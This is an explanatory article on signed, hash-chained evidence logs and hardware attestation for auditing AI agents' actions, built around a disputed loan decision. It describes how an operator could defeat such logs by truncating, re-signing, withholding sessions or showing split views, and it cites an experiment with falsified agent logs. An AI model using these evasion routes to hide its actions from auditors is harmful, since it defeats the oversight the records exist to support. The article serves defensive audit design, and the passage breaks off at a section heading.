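# Tamper-evident evidence chains for AI system behaviour and how an oracle verifies execution attestations

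## What evidence chains and attestations are

An evidence chain is a sequence of signed records, each containing a hash, or short fingerprint, of the record before it. Operators of AI systems can use such chains to document what a system did, such as which inputs it received and which tools it called. The chain is tamper-evident because changing a record later leaves a mismatch that a checker can find, but the chain doesn't prevent the change. An attestation is a signed statement about which program and platform are running, made by a component, usually a chip, that should be outside the operator's control. The software that writes the chain normally runs on the operator's own machines, so a checker needs an attestation to know what that software was before relying on the records.

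Suppose a lender's AI agent turns down a loan application and the applicant complains. The lender replies that the agent ran on version 4 of its model, which an outside firm had audited, and applied lending policy 7. It provides a signed log as proof. The applicant's lawyer suspects that the lender had quietly switched to a cheaper, unaudited model. She can check every signature in the log, but they may all be valid even if she is right. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, discusses nearly the same case, in which an operator has a regulatory duty to run an audited model version. He objects that "the witness is also the suspect", because every field in the log comes from the same software whose integrity is in question.

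### Hashes, signatures and links

A hash function turns data of almost any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Capitalising the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its SHA-256 hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government's specification for these functions, requires that it be computationally infeasible to find a message that fits a given hash, or to find two different messages with the same hash. If someone changes one figure in the lender's log, its hash will almost certainly change, and anyone who kept the old hash can detect this by comparing the two, even if they never kept a copy of the log.

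Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash doesn't show who made a record. To show that, the lender needs a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) gives the usual account, in which the sender signs with the private key and the receiver uses the public key to verify that the message came from that person. If the lender's software signs "application 118 declined" and somebody later edits the line to "approved", the check fails. In the loan case, the signer is a program on a server with access to a key, so a valid signature establishes only that something with access to the key signed exactly these words.

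The hash link joins the records together. A very small chain might look like this:

```
record 1:  application 118 received
record 2:  policy 7 loaded            + hash of record 1
record 3:  application 118 declined   + hash of record 2
```

Real formats carry more fields, such as who authorised the action. If someone changes "policy 7" to "policy 6" in record 2, the hash of record 2 no longer matches the one inside record 3. If someone removes record 2, record 3 points to a record that isn't there. To hide either change, a forger has to rewrite and re-sign every later record, which an intruder without the key cannot do. The lender can do it easily, because its software holds the key. The lender can also remove records from the end of the chain, where no later hash would expose the gap.

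### How a chip records what a machine loaded

Software is poorly suited to verifying its own integrity. For example, Osborn and Challener note that malicious code running with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch it off. A machine therefore needs to record what it loaded somewhere outside its main memory. On most business PCs, that place is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the specification, and the latest version of its *TPM 2.0 Library* dates from March 2026. According to Osborn and Challener, the designers wanted the chip to add a dollar or less to the price of a PC, so they made it passive, meaning that it only responds to commands.

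The chip contains special registers, each the size of one hash, which no software can set directly. Software can only send the chip a new measurement, usually the hash of a piece of code, and the chip then updates the register:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. Suppose a register starts at zero and the machine loads a bootloader with hash *b*, then an operating system kernel with hash *k*. The register ends at H(H(0 || *b*) || *k*). If the machine had sent the two measurements in the opposite order, the register would hold a different value, H(H(0 || *k*) || *b*). The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) describes the result as unique to the order and combination of the measurements that went in.

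An operator who has loaded something unapproved would have to find a further measurement that changes the register to the approved value. This means finding an input that produces a given hash, the first of the two tasks on NIST's list. Restarting the machine resets the register, but also restarts measurement from the first instruction.

This is the same construction as the hash link in an evidence chain, except that the chip keeps only the latest value. That value takes up a few bytes however many measurements it covers, but nobody can interpret it without already knowing what to expect. So the machine also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. A checker runs the log through the formula and compares the result with the register. If they match, the log is accurate, and the checker can decide which entries are acceptable.

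Because the chip is passive, other code has to send it measurements. In measured boot, each piece of code measures the next by hashing it, and sends the hash to the chip before letting that next piece run. Nothing runs before the first piece to measure it, so Osborn and Challener want it completely write-protected. The scheme depends on every component measuring what it starts, because a program that starts unmeasured leaves no trace in the registers.

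This gap matters in practice for AI systems. Measured boot covers firmware and the early parts of the operating system. A register reflects a model's weights, the numbers that make version 4 behave differently from version 3, only if a measured program hashes the weights file and sends the result to the register. Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this today. The lender could therefore produce a valid attestation of its server that contains no information about which model was running.

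The registers also don't stop a platform from entering an insecure state. Under the Trusted Computing Group's design philosophy, a platform may enter any state as long as it reports that state accurately. Somebody else has to decide whether the state is acceptable.

### Enclaves, quotes and nonces

A TPM records what a machine loaded but doesn't protect a program while it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, does both. The processor isolates the enclave from the rest of the machine, typically by encrypting its memory, so that even the operating system and its administrator can't read or change what is inside. An attestation can then cover the enclave's contents instead of everything the machine has loaded since startup, which may leave the checker far less code to assess.

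All of this depends on the hardware being secure. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip, and extracting them is expensive because it takes tools such as ion beams and electron microscopes. Most attackers will never try. But the lender in the example owns the machine and keeps it in its own building, so a checker can't rule out a physical attack the way a bank customer worried about remote hackers might.

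A TPM or an enclave produces a signed report called a quote. It contains the platform's measurements, or a hash of them, and can include a small amount of data from the requester. Osborn and Challener describe the exchange for a laptop joining a company network. The company's server generates a random number and sends it to the laptop, where software passes it to the TPM and requests a quote. The TPM hashes its register values together with the number and signs the result. The server then checks the signature with the matching public key.

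Without a further safeguard, a dishonest operator could write a false quote and have the chip sign it as ordinary data. To prevent this, the TPM's designers restricted the attestation key, which signs quotes, to signing hashes that the TPM itself has computed. Every genuine quote begins with a fixed 32-bit marker. When the TPM hashes data from outside, it checks whether the data begins with that marker. If it does, the TPM does not issue the ticket required to sign the hash with the attestation key.

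The random number is a nonce, a fresh value that the checker uses once. Without it, the lender could request a quote while the audited model was running, save it, and present it for years. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that if the nonce comes back inside the quote, the checker knows the hardware signed after the nonce was generated, but not when the measurements were made. A register filled in January will still yield a fresh quote in March, so the checker can't use the nonce to detect that the lender swapped the model in February without measuring the new one.

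### The attestation roles and the oracle

The word "attestation" has two meanings, both of which the Trusted Computing Group (2024) quotes from NIST. In the first, hardware holds a set of measurements, someone signs them, and the requester validates the signature and the measurements. In the second, an attestation is a statement that something has met specified requirements, such as a supplier's certification of where its software came from or an auditor's letter about version 4. Evidence chains use the first meaning. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* describes the purpose of this kind of attestation as determining that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software "without unauthorized modifications".

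RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, defines the common vocabulary for the roles in attestation. It was published in January 2023 through the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body responsible for most internet protocols. The document is informational and not a formal standard, but it represents that body's consensus, and Sokolov builds his proposal on it.

The attester is the system being examined, here the lender's server and its chip or enclave. It produces evidence, such as a quote. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result. In the dispute, that is the applicant's lawyer or, later, a court or regulator. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, assures the verifier that the hardware can measure and sign properly, for example with a certificate for the chip's public key. A reference value provider gives the verifier the measurements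 that an approved system should show. The audit firm might do this for the lender by publishing the hash of the version 4 weights. There can be more than one acceptable value, for example when several versions are approved.

Birkholz and colleagues divide the attester into a part that measures and a part that is measured, and they require that the measured part be unable to falsify the measurements. A model server that computes and reports its own hash fails this requirement, however secure its signature is.

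The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the first, which the RFC compares to a passport, the lender sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that to anyone who asks. In the second, which resembles an employer's background check, the lender sends the evidence to the lawyer, who forwards it to the verifier. Either way, the lawyer needs to trust the verifier's key but can leave the details of chips and registers to the verifier.

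RFC 9334 allows one organisation to hold several roles at once. This is harmless when a relying party runs its own verifier, but when a lender runs the verifier for its own server, the result is one more self-report. Sokolov compares an agent's log to an aircraft logbook, which the crew may well keep honestly and carefully. A flight recorder is credible because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. He wants both, since the logbook records who authorised what and the recorder provides the assurance.

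He also concedes that hardware attestation only changes whom the lawyer has to trust. She no longer has to believe the lender about its software, but she has to believe the chip's manufacturer and the verifier. The Trusted Computing Group calls the lowest components "roots of trust" and defines them as parts that must behave as expected because nobody can detect their misbehaviour. Certificates can show who built a root and how, and experts can evaluate its design, but a checker cannot observe it running.

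In the context of evidence chains, an oracle is the verifier, the party whose verdict on an attestation and its evidence others rely on. A blockchain oracle, by contrast, is a service that supplies outside facts, such as a share price, to a program running on a blockchain. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides if a program's output for a given test is correct. The verifier in the loan case judges evidence about a machine and what ran on it. It doesn't report facts about the wider world, and it can't tell whether application 118 deserved a loan.

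### Two kinds of measurement and four questions

In the TPM literature, a measurement is nearly always a hash of code, configuration or data. In AI evaluation, it is a result about behaviour, such as a benchmark score. Both kinds appear in the same evidence, so they need separate names. A platform measurement is a hash of loaded code, configuration or model weights that the platform records. A behavioural measurement is a result about what the AI system did, such as a score or the logged refusal of application 118. Neither can replace the other, because the hash of version 4's weights identifies the file exactly but does not show how the model treats loan applicants, and a score of 98% on a fairness test does not show which model earned it.

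The boundary is not always clear, because the specification lets a platform put anything meaningful into a register, including a data value. An operator could send a benchmark score to the chip and get it back inside a signed quote. The chip would make the score hard to change afterwards, but the score would still be a behavioural measurement, only as reliable as the program that computed it.

Anyone who receives a chain of such records needs to find out four separate things. The last column of the table lists a way the lender could cheat while leaving every signature valid.

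| Question | What it asks | A cheat that passes every signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has anyone altered the record? | None, for a cheat who lacks the signing key |
| Completeness | Is anything missing? | The lender runs the agent three times and hands over only the third run |
| Origin | What produced the record? | An unaudited model makes the decision and the log names version 4 |
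| Validity | Does the record measure what people take it to measure? | The software writes "policy 7 applied" whenever it opens the policy file |

A signature can reveal that a log was changed after signing, unless whoever changed it holds the key and can sign it again. The other three cheats happen before signing. The lender's software signs a log that is selective, false about the model, or misleading about the policy, and the signature is still valid.

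Sokolov ran a small trial showing that integrity and origin need separate checks, because the signature check can succeed while the origin check fails. He emulated a TPM in software, with one register holding a digest that stood for the model. When he put in a different digest, as if someone had swapped the model, the signature on the quote still verified. The checking program detected the swap only when it compared the registers with the reference values. Because the trial used an emulated chip and a placeholder instead of real model weights, it can't establish anything about the security of actual hardware.

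Attestation addresses the origin question, but it can help indirectly with completeness and validity. Once the lawyer knows exactly which program wrote the log, she can have an expert read that program to find out whether it records every run and what makes it write "policy 7 applied". She still needs the expert because even a perfect attestation shows only that the program ran, and the program may be badly designed. The Trusted Computing Group treats trust as an expectation of behaviour and warns that predictable behaviour, such as a thief's stealing, need not deserve trust.

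### Why the attestation comes first

The behavioural records are only as reliable as the program that wrote them, so the oracle must identify that program before relying on them. In outline, it checks that the quote's signature traces back to hardware that an endorser vouches for, that the nonce is the one the oracle issued, and that the platform measurements match the reference values. It must also confirm that the records came from the machine that produced the quote, because otherwise the lender could present a quote from an uncompromised machine with a log from a different one.

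A reader has to establish which program wrote the log before relying on it, because nothing in the log can prove this. An honest program runs the fairness test and records the score of 98%, but a dishonest program can skip the test and record the same score. The two records can be identical, so studying them won't show whether the test was run. A well-built platform measures the program from below the lender's software, so the validity of those measurements doesn't depend on what the log contains.

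A failed attestation doesn't show that the log is false. The agent may have declined application 118 for good reasons, under policy 7, on version 4. But the oracle has only a signed assertion from an unidentified program, which the applicant's lawyer already had before the oracle was involved. Birkholz and colleagues specify that, by default, a relying party doesn't believe an attester is compliant until it receives an authentic result that satisfies its own policy.

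## A signed hash chain of an agent's actions

*The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) specifies exactly how to compute each hash and what a checker should conclude when something doesn't match, which the loan example left open. It does so for evidence.action, a record type that documents a single action by an AI agent. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Msebenzi submitted it as an individual on 28 July 2026, and it has no status as a standard. The format protects well against an outsider who edits the log, but much less against an operator who holds the signing key. Msebenzi's central claim about missing records is too strong.

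### What one record contains

An evidence.action record is a JSON object, which is a set of named fields written as text. Suppose the lender's agent looks up an applicant's credit history. A shortened version of the record might look like this, with letters such as h0 and a1 standing for hashes:

```
seq                 1
session_id          S
prev_hash           h0
key_thumbprint      K
event               tool_call: credit_lookup
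                    args_hash a1, result_hash r1
                    outcome: executed
request_commitment  c1
sig                 signature over all of the above
```

The sequence number gives the record's position in its session, counting from zero. A session is the stretch of work that forms one chain. The previous hash links the record to the one before it. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a simpler signed receipt without such a link, made up of an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the arguments and the result, a time and a signature. If somebody deleted one of these receipts, the contents of the others would not show that it was missing.

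The argument hash covers what the agent sent to the tool, and the result hash covers what came back. Logging only hashes keeps the applicant's credit history out of the log, but if the lender later hands the history over, the applicant's lawyer can hash it and compare it with the logged hash. This also helps operators who have to erase personal data. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a service that decides what agents may do, the hash chain covers only hashes of the data, so the operator can wipe the data and still show an unbroken chain. But hashing hides short, predictable values poorly, because anyone can hash every likely value and look for a match.

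The outcome field has five possible values. "Executed" means the action ran to completion, "errored" means it failed while running, and "timed_out" means it took too long. "Blocked" means an automatic gate stopped the action before it started, and "denied" means a policy or a person refused it. Msebenzi requires software to record all five, because a log of only successes "cannot show that a gate ever fired". If the lender's agent tried to open the applicant's medical records and a filter stopped it, the applicant's lawyer would want to know about both the attempt and the filter. Software must also report any failure to write a record, because a dropped record would otherwise look the same as an action that never happened. Msebenzi lets the operator decide whether the agent may continue after such a failure.

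The request commitment is a hash of what the agent asked to do. For a tool call, it covers the type of action, the tool and the argument hash, but not the outcome or the time. A gate that approves actions in advance could compute the same hash from the request. If the approval and the record contained the same commitment, a checker would know that both concern the same request. Nobody has built this connection yet. Msebenzi acknowledges that in his reference software, chirindo, the field that should point to the approval is either empty or contains the record's own hash.

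### Why the bytes must be canonical

A hash depends on the exact bytes, but JSON allows many ways of writing the same data. For example, most programs treat these two lines as equal, although their hashes differ:

```
{"policy": 7.0, "application": 118}
{"application":118,"policy":7}
```

If the lender's software hashed the first form and the lawyer's software hashed the second, an unaltered record would fail verification. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, prevents this by defining a single canonical form. It removes spaces between elements, sorts fields by name at every level and allows only one way to write each number. Both lines above then become the second one. Lists keep their order, since the order may carry meaning. The RFC, published in June 2020, is informational, so it isn't an internet standard either.

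Canonical form doesn't remove every ambiguity. The scheme stores numbers in a 64-bit format that can't represent every large integer, so the account number 9007199254740993 would become 9007199254740992, and two different accounts would share a hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. Repeated field names cause a similar problem, because a lenient program that reads "policy" twice in one object keeps the last value and reports no error. Msebenzi requires the verifier to reject both kinds of input before hashing. Chirindo follows this rule except for some very large numbers written with an exponent.

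### Linking the records and anchoring the first

The software computes a record's hash by removing the signature, putting the rest into canonical form and applying SHA-256. The next record stores this hash as its previous hash. Msebenzi leaves the signature out because one signature can sometimes have several encodings, and a harmless re-encoding would otherwise break the chain. The signature separately covers the same content, including the previous hash, so it indirectly commits the signer to every earlier record.

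The first record has no predecessor, so its previous hash is a computed starting value, called the genesis:

genesis = H({version, session_id, "genesis"})

The starting value depends on the session, so a chain can't pass as the beginning of a different one. Other formats start every chain from the same row of zeros. The braces are also needed because, if the software just joined the values together, version "x/0" with session "123" would give the same text as version "x/01" with session "23".

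### The verification algorithm

A verifier needs the chain file and the public key, and it never contacts the operator's running system. Msebenzi lists twelve steps, and the verifier stops at the first failure. The verifier parses the file strictly and fetches the key, refusing any address that doesn't use HTTPS. It then checks the key against the thumbprint, a public-key hash that the signer put in the record.

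The verifier then checks that each record's sequence number matches its place in the file and that its previous hash matches the one just computed for the preceding record. It recomputes the request commitment from the event, checks the signature, and checks that the timestamps don't run backwards by more than a set tolerance. Finally, it checks the checkpoint, if the file has one. A checkpoint is a separately signed note of the number of records in the chain and the last hash.

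The verifier returns one of three verdicts:

- VALID means that every check passed.
- INVALID means that the verifier found the key and the record failed against it, for example because the signature was wrong.
- UNVERIFIABLE means that the verifier couldn't complete the calculation. The key may be unreachable, a link may be broken or the request commitment may not match.

Software must treat both INVALID and UNVERIFIABLE as failures. Msebenzi keeps them separate so that, he argues, a user can tell a rewritten record from an unreachable key, but his algorithm doesn't fully achieve this. The verifier checks the request commitment before the signature, so if somebody changes the tool's name in a record, the commitment stops matching and the verdict is UNVERIFIABLE, the same as when the key server is down. A user therefore needs to see which check failed, and Msebenzi allows verifiers to report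 this alongside the verdict.

Msebenzi states that, unless the user has specified the expected key in advance, VALID shows only that the chain is consistent under the key presented. Without that check, someone could re-sign the records with a different key, put that key's thumbprint into them, and the chain would still pass. The applicant's lawyer should therefore get the lender's thumbprint from somewhere other than the log, preferably before any dispute.

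### A four-record session

Suppose the lender's agent handles application 118 in one session. The genesis value is g, and h0 to h3 are the hashes of the four records:

```
record 0   prev g    read lending policy 7       executed
record 1   prev h0   look up credit history      executed
record 2   prev h1   look up medical records     blocked
record 3   prev h2   decline application 118     executed
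```

The table shows what a verifier finds after various changes if the file has no checkpoint. Only the last change requires the signing key.

| Change | What the verifier finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Record 2 now names the credit tool | The request commitment doesn't match | UNVERIFIABLE |
| Record 3's outcome now reads "errored" | The signature fails | INVALID |
| Record 2 is gone | The record numbered 3 is in position 2 | UNVERIFIABLE |
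| Records 1 and 2 have changed places | The record numbered 2 is in position 1 | UNVERIFIABLE |
| Record 3 is gone | Nothing wrong | VALID |
| The key holder has rewritten record 2 and re-signed records 2 and 3 | Nothing wrong | VALID |

An outsider who removes record 2 can renumber record 3 to close the gap and change its previous hash from h2 to h1. But the lender's signature covers both fields, so the altered record fails the signature check.

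The last record can be deleted without changing the others, because the three that remain are exactly the file as it stood before the agent declined the application. A checkpoint with a count of four would expose the deletion, but Msebenzi makes checkpoints optional, so the outsider can delete the checkpoint too. If the format required a checkpoint, the outsider would need an older one that matched the shorter chain, while the lender could sign a new one with a count of three.

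The lender can also remove the blocked lookup from the middle. It renumbers the decision as record 2, sets the previous hash to h1 and signs again. The new chain is as valid as the old one. Msebenzi calls this equivocation, meaning that the signer produces two histories that are each internally consistent but disagree with each other. A verifier who has only one of them can't discover the other.

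These two cases contradict part of Msebenzi's definition of an evidence record, which requires a chain in which "removal, insertion, or reordering of any record is detectable from the records alone". This holds for the middle of a chain when the attacker lacks the key, but not for the end of a chain or against anyone who can re-sign, so evidence.action doesn't meet its own definition, read literally. Msebenzi concedes the re-signing problem in his security discussion but doesn't mention cutting records from the end. None of the six test files in his main conformance set is a shortened chain.

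The lender could also withhold an entire session. Each session has its own chain, and no chain refers to any other. Msebenzi mentions another draft that requires one continuous chain per agent, which would reveal a missing session unless it was the latest one.

Developers of similar logs describe the same limits. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots, warns that hash chaining doesn't stop an attacker from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new chain. In *Halo-record* (2026), a news article about an open-source log for agents, Zorz explains that an operator can delete one embarrassing day's records and re-seal the chain. The usual remedy is for an outside party to keep a copy of the latest hash.

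*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short, general proof that checking signed entries cannot show that no action was left out. Suppose the lender claims that its agent never accessed medical records. The signed entries would be identical if the agent had accessed them and the lender had left the action out, so no check of those entries can support the claim. Refuting a claim is easier, because a single authentic record of a forbidden action is enough, provided that the checker also has a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

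### Keys that change after every entry

Evidence.action doesn't require the signing key to change, so a thief who steals the key on Friday can forge Monday's records. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log that limits this damage. They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. One of their examples is an electronic wallet that contacts its bank only occasionally. The wallet and the bank share a secret starting key, and the wallet replaces its key after every entry. Without the encryption that the full scheme also includes, the steps are:

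```
chain value = H(previous chain value, entry)
tag         = MAC(current key, chain value)
next key    = H(current key)
```

A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum that only somebody with the same secret key can produce or check. The wallet erases each key after computing the next one. A thief who breaks in just after entry 50 finds the key for entry 51, but to forge entry 30 he would have to run the hash function backwards to recover that entry's key. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward security. The bank has the starting key, so it can compute all the later ones and check every tag.

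The thief can write whatever he likes from entry 51 onwards. Schneier and Kelsey accept that no security measure can protect entries written after a break-in. They consider the main limitation to be that a thief can leave the old entries alone and continue the log, so the bank can't be sure when the break-in happened.

The thief can also delete recent entries, which may include signs of the break-in. To defend against this, Schneier and Kelsey have the wallet finish each log by writing a closing record and erasing its key, so a thief can't later create a valid closing record at an earlier point. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, pointed out that this doesn't protect entries in an open log that the bank hasn't yet received. The bank can't tell how many entries the wallet has written, so if the thief deletes entries 41 to 50, the file looks like a log that stopped at entry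 40. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. The thief still can't extend the shortened log convincingly, because a new entry 41 would need a key that the wallet has already erased.

Ma and Tsudik propose an aggregate signature as the remedy. The software combines each new signature with a running signature for the whole log, then erases the new one. The thief can't remove the last ten signatures from the aggregate, so he can't produce a valid signature for the first 40 entries alone. However, checking one entry requires verifying the entire log. Keeping the separate signatures would avoid this, but without further protection, anyone could use them to build a valid aggregate for a shorter log.

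Forward security protects an honest operator's log from someone who later steals the signing key, but it doesn't help much when the operator is the suspect. The lender could keep a copy of the starting key and regenerate every key after it. To rule this out, the applicant's lawyer would need evidence that the lender's program erases its keys, which requires hardware attestation.

### Evidence items of a fixed size

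Msebenzi's records vary in length with the action they describe. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) argues that this length can leak information. In a clinical trial, for example, an unusually large record may reveal that a patient had a scan. Kao's evidence items therefore have a fixed number of fields, each a hash of one aspect of the event, such as its inputs, outputs or the model version. One signature covers all the fields. Kao works for Codebat Technologies, which uses variants of this design, and reports that eight to twelve fields are often enough for clinical and pharmaceutical work.

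The fields conceal what happened, so an auditor can't read an item on its own. To check it, she must recompute every field from the original event, so the lender would have to store its loan files as well as the evidence.

Kao proves that an attacker can't make one item fit two different events without finding a hash collision, which is a pair of inputs with the same hash. With *k* fields, the attacker's chance of success is at most *k* times the chance of finding a collision. Kao also proves non-equivocation, but uses the word differently from Msebenzi, to mean that two different sequences of items can't lead to the same final chain value without a collision. The lender could still rewrite its history, but the rewritten version would have a different final value, so somebody outside the lender's control who has the original value could detect the change.

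Evidence items are quick to produce and check. On synthetic events, Kao's prototype took 28.4 microseconds to produce one item on a single processor thread, or about 35,000 items a second. Sixteen cores produced about 280,000 a second, eight times as many. Checking an item took 6.1 microseconds on the processor and 2.5 on a mid-range graphics chip. Kao estimates that a million items take up a few gigabytes, including signatures and some metadata. Twelve 32-byte fields and a typical 64-byte signature total 448 bytes, or less than half a gigabyte per million items, so most of that space must go to something else. Kao leaves forward security to future work.

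### What the records do not prove

Msebenzi sets out the limits of his format in unusual detail. A record contains no evidence of which model, prompt or software produced the action. It has a field for the name and version of the software that wrote it, but that software fills in the field itself. In the loan dispute, even a perfect chain would therefore not show whether the lender used version 4, which is the lawyer's main question.

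A record also does not show that an action was correct, useful or safe, since an operator can honestly record a harmful result. The operator supplies the timestamp, and Msebenzi forbids verifiers from treating it as evidence of when something happened.

Msebenzi notes that because the operator signs its own records, they don't count as evidence of a system's trustworthiness in the sense of RFC 9334. A valid chain also doesn't show that the customer received the recorded output or, if a record refers to a payment, that anyone delivered what the customer paid for.

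## Keeping the chain where the operator cannot rewrite it

The lender can rewrite its log because it holds both the log and the signing key. If it has to send each record to an outside party soon after the agent acts, it can't later change or remove that record without creating a mismatch with the outsider's copy. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) develops this idea into a full procedure and calls the outside party an evidence custodian. The document is an Internet-Draft from April 2026 that expires on 15 October 2026, and it is not a standard. Under this procedure, the lender can still fail to send a record, and Emirdag overstates how easily anyone would notice.

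SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a general architecture for registering signed statements in a log that others can check. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues published it on the internet standards track in June 2026 as *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, and they liken registration to notarisation. They had software supply chains in mind, where a statement might list a program's components, but the log doesn't need to parse the statements it registers. Emirdag applies the same architecture to the actions of AI agents.

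### From signature to receipt

Emirdag requires one record for every "material action", such as moving money, changing a contract, accessing regulated data or making a decision that affects someone's rights. Declining application 118 therefore needs a record, which goes through five steps:

1. The lender's software writes the record and replaces sensitive values, such as the applicant's income, with hashes. The custodian rejects any credit decision that has no such redaction.
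2. The software hashes the content and computes a chain hash, using the formula below.
3. The lender signs the record with a key that it registered with the custodian in advance.
4. The custodian checks the signature, the sequence number, the link to the previous record and the timestamps.
5. The custodian adds the record to the chain and returns a receipt, signed with its own key. The receipt contains the record's identifier, chain hash, sequence number and time of admission.

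chain hash = H(content hash || previous chain hash || action time || agent ID)

The custodian can check this formula without reading the loan file, because the hashes are sent in a separate header. If the lender later changes the decision and signs it again, the new chain hash won't match the receipt.

The receipt also gives the applicant's lawyer a time that didn't come from the lender, so she knows that the record existed when the custodian admitted it. She knows less about when the agent acted. The lender's software must report a capture time within 300 seconds of submission, but it supplies that time itself. Emirdag also sets no limit on the delay between the action and its capture, so the lender could register a month-old decision today.

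Each agent has one chain, which continues through restarts and model updates. Once the custodian has the records, the lender can't hide an embarrassing session, which it could do if each session had its own chain, as in Msebenzi's design. However, the lender assigns the agent identifiers, so it could run a second agent without the custodian knowing.

### Merkle trees

Emirdag's custodian keeps a plain hash chain. Most transparency logs, which are append-only logs that outsiders can check, use a Merkle tree instead. The log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. For eight records, numbered 0 to 7, the tree looks like this:

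```
                  root
             /            \
            E              F
          /   \          /   \
         A     B        C     D
        / \   / \      / \   / \
       h0 h1 h2 h3    h4 h5 h6 h7
```

Here h3 is the hash of record 3, and each capital letter is the hash of the two values below it, joined end to end. Changing any record changes the root, so one signature on the root commits the log to all eight records.

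Suppose record 3 is the refusal of application 118. To prove that it is in the log, the custodian sends the lawyer three hashes: h2, A and F. She computes h3 from the record herself and works upwards:

```
B    = H(h2 || h3)
E    = H(A || B)
root = H(E || F)
```

If her result equals the signed root, record 3 is in the log at that position. This is an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million records needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

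A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier date. Suppose the lawyer saved the root, H(E || C), when the log had six records. The log now has eight, and the custodian sends her C, D and E. She checks that E and C produce the root she saved, then that the same two values, together with D, produce the new root. If somebody had altered or removed any of the first six records, E or C would be different and one of the checks would fail.

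Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described efficient tree structures for tamper-evident logs in 2009. In 2013, Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified Certificate Transparency, which applied Merkle trees to the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. The companies that issue certificates submit them to public logs, where a website's owner can look for certificates they never requested. Birkholz and colleagues describe SCITT as a generalisation of Certificate Transparency.

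Emirdag argues that a receipt containing a chain hash gives "the same structural guarantee" as a Merkle inclusion proof. The receipt does fix the record's position. But to connect record 3 to the latest hash in a chain of a million records, the lawyer would have to process nearly a million links instead of the twenty hashes in a Merkle proof, and a plain chain has no short consistency proof. The draft also requires compliance with the SCITT architecture but doesn't yet comply itself, because SCITT requires receipts in a common format and Emirdag leaves the move to that format to a later revision.

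### Split views and witnesses

These proofs connect a record to the root that the lawyer received, but they don't show whether the regulator received the same root. A dishonest custodian could keep two versions of the log and give each person a root and proofs from a different version, and every check would succeed for both. This is called a split view, or equivocation in the SCITT standard, which is also the word Msebenzi uses for a signer who produces two histories.

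Emirdag overstates what SCITT does by writing that it "guarantees" that two relying parties can't see different versions of a chain. In the standard, non-equivocation means that all of a log's proofs come from a single history, and auditors with access to the log have to check for it. Emirdag requires restricted access to the chains for privacy, so fewer people can check. The draft also lists the custodian's honesty as an assumption.

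Without the lender's key, a dishonest custodian can't alter a record in Emirdag's chain or drop one from the middle, but it can show somebody an older, shorter version of the chain. If the lender helps, the two can fabricate any history, and nobody who relies only on that custodian's receipts will detect it. Emirdag calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system".

Adding more parties makes a split view harder to maintain. A witness is an independent party that signs the latest state of a log it has seen. If the lawyer and the regulator both insist on a signature from the same honest witness, the custodian can't give them different roots for a log of the same length. SCITT also lets an issuer register one statement with several logs and collect a receipt from each. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, recommends publishing the root somewhere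 outside the log operator's control, such as a public blockchain or a timestamping service, perhaps hourly or daily. If somebody compares the log with the published roots, the lender and the custodian can then rewrite only the records added since the last publication.

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) is an experimental protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems. Its grading scheme includes witnesses and has three levels of assurance. Each level includes the checks of the level above it in the table.

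| Level | What the checker establishes | What the lender could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AIREP-Core | The record has a valid structure and its hashes agree | Make up a whole new chain, as anyone else could |
| AIREP-Authenticated | The signature comes from a key that the checker accepts as the lender's and that is still valid | Cut off the latest records, or rewrite the chain and sign it again |
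| AIREP-Witnessed | An independent witness recently signed the chain's latest hash and length | Leave an action out before recording it, or record it falsely |

A witness needs more than a different key to be independent, because one party can hold many keys. It must also have a separate identity that the checker accepts, and the checker's own policy must explicitly treat the witness as independent of the lender. If the checker lacks the information to test a level, the software reports that level as "withheld", and the record stays at the level below.

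Abak acknowledges that even the top level doesn't rule out a split view, because a compromised witness can sign two conflicting histories. To find a split view, people have to compare what several witnesses or observers saw, or use a public log that outsiders audit. AIREP provides neither. AIREP has also had little outside testing. Joel Hillier of the company Certisyn wrote an independent checker for the current version, which agreed with the expected result in 17 of 18 test cases. Abak attributes the mismatch to an error in the expected results.

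### Two kinds of completeness

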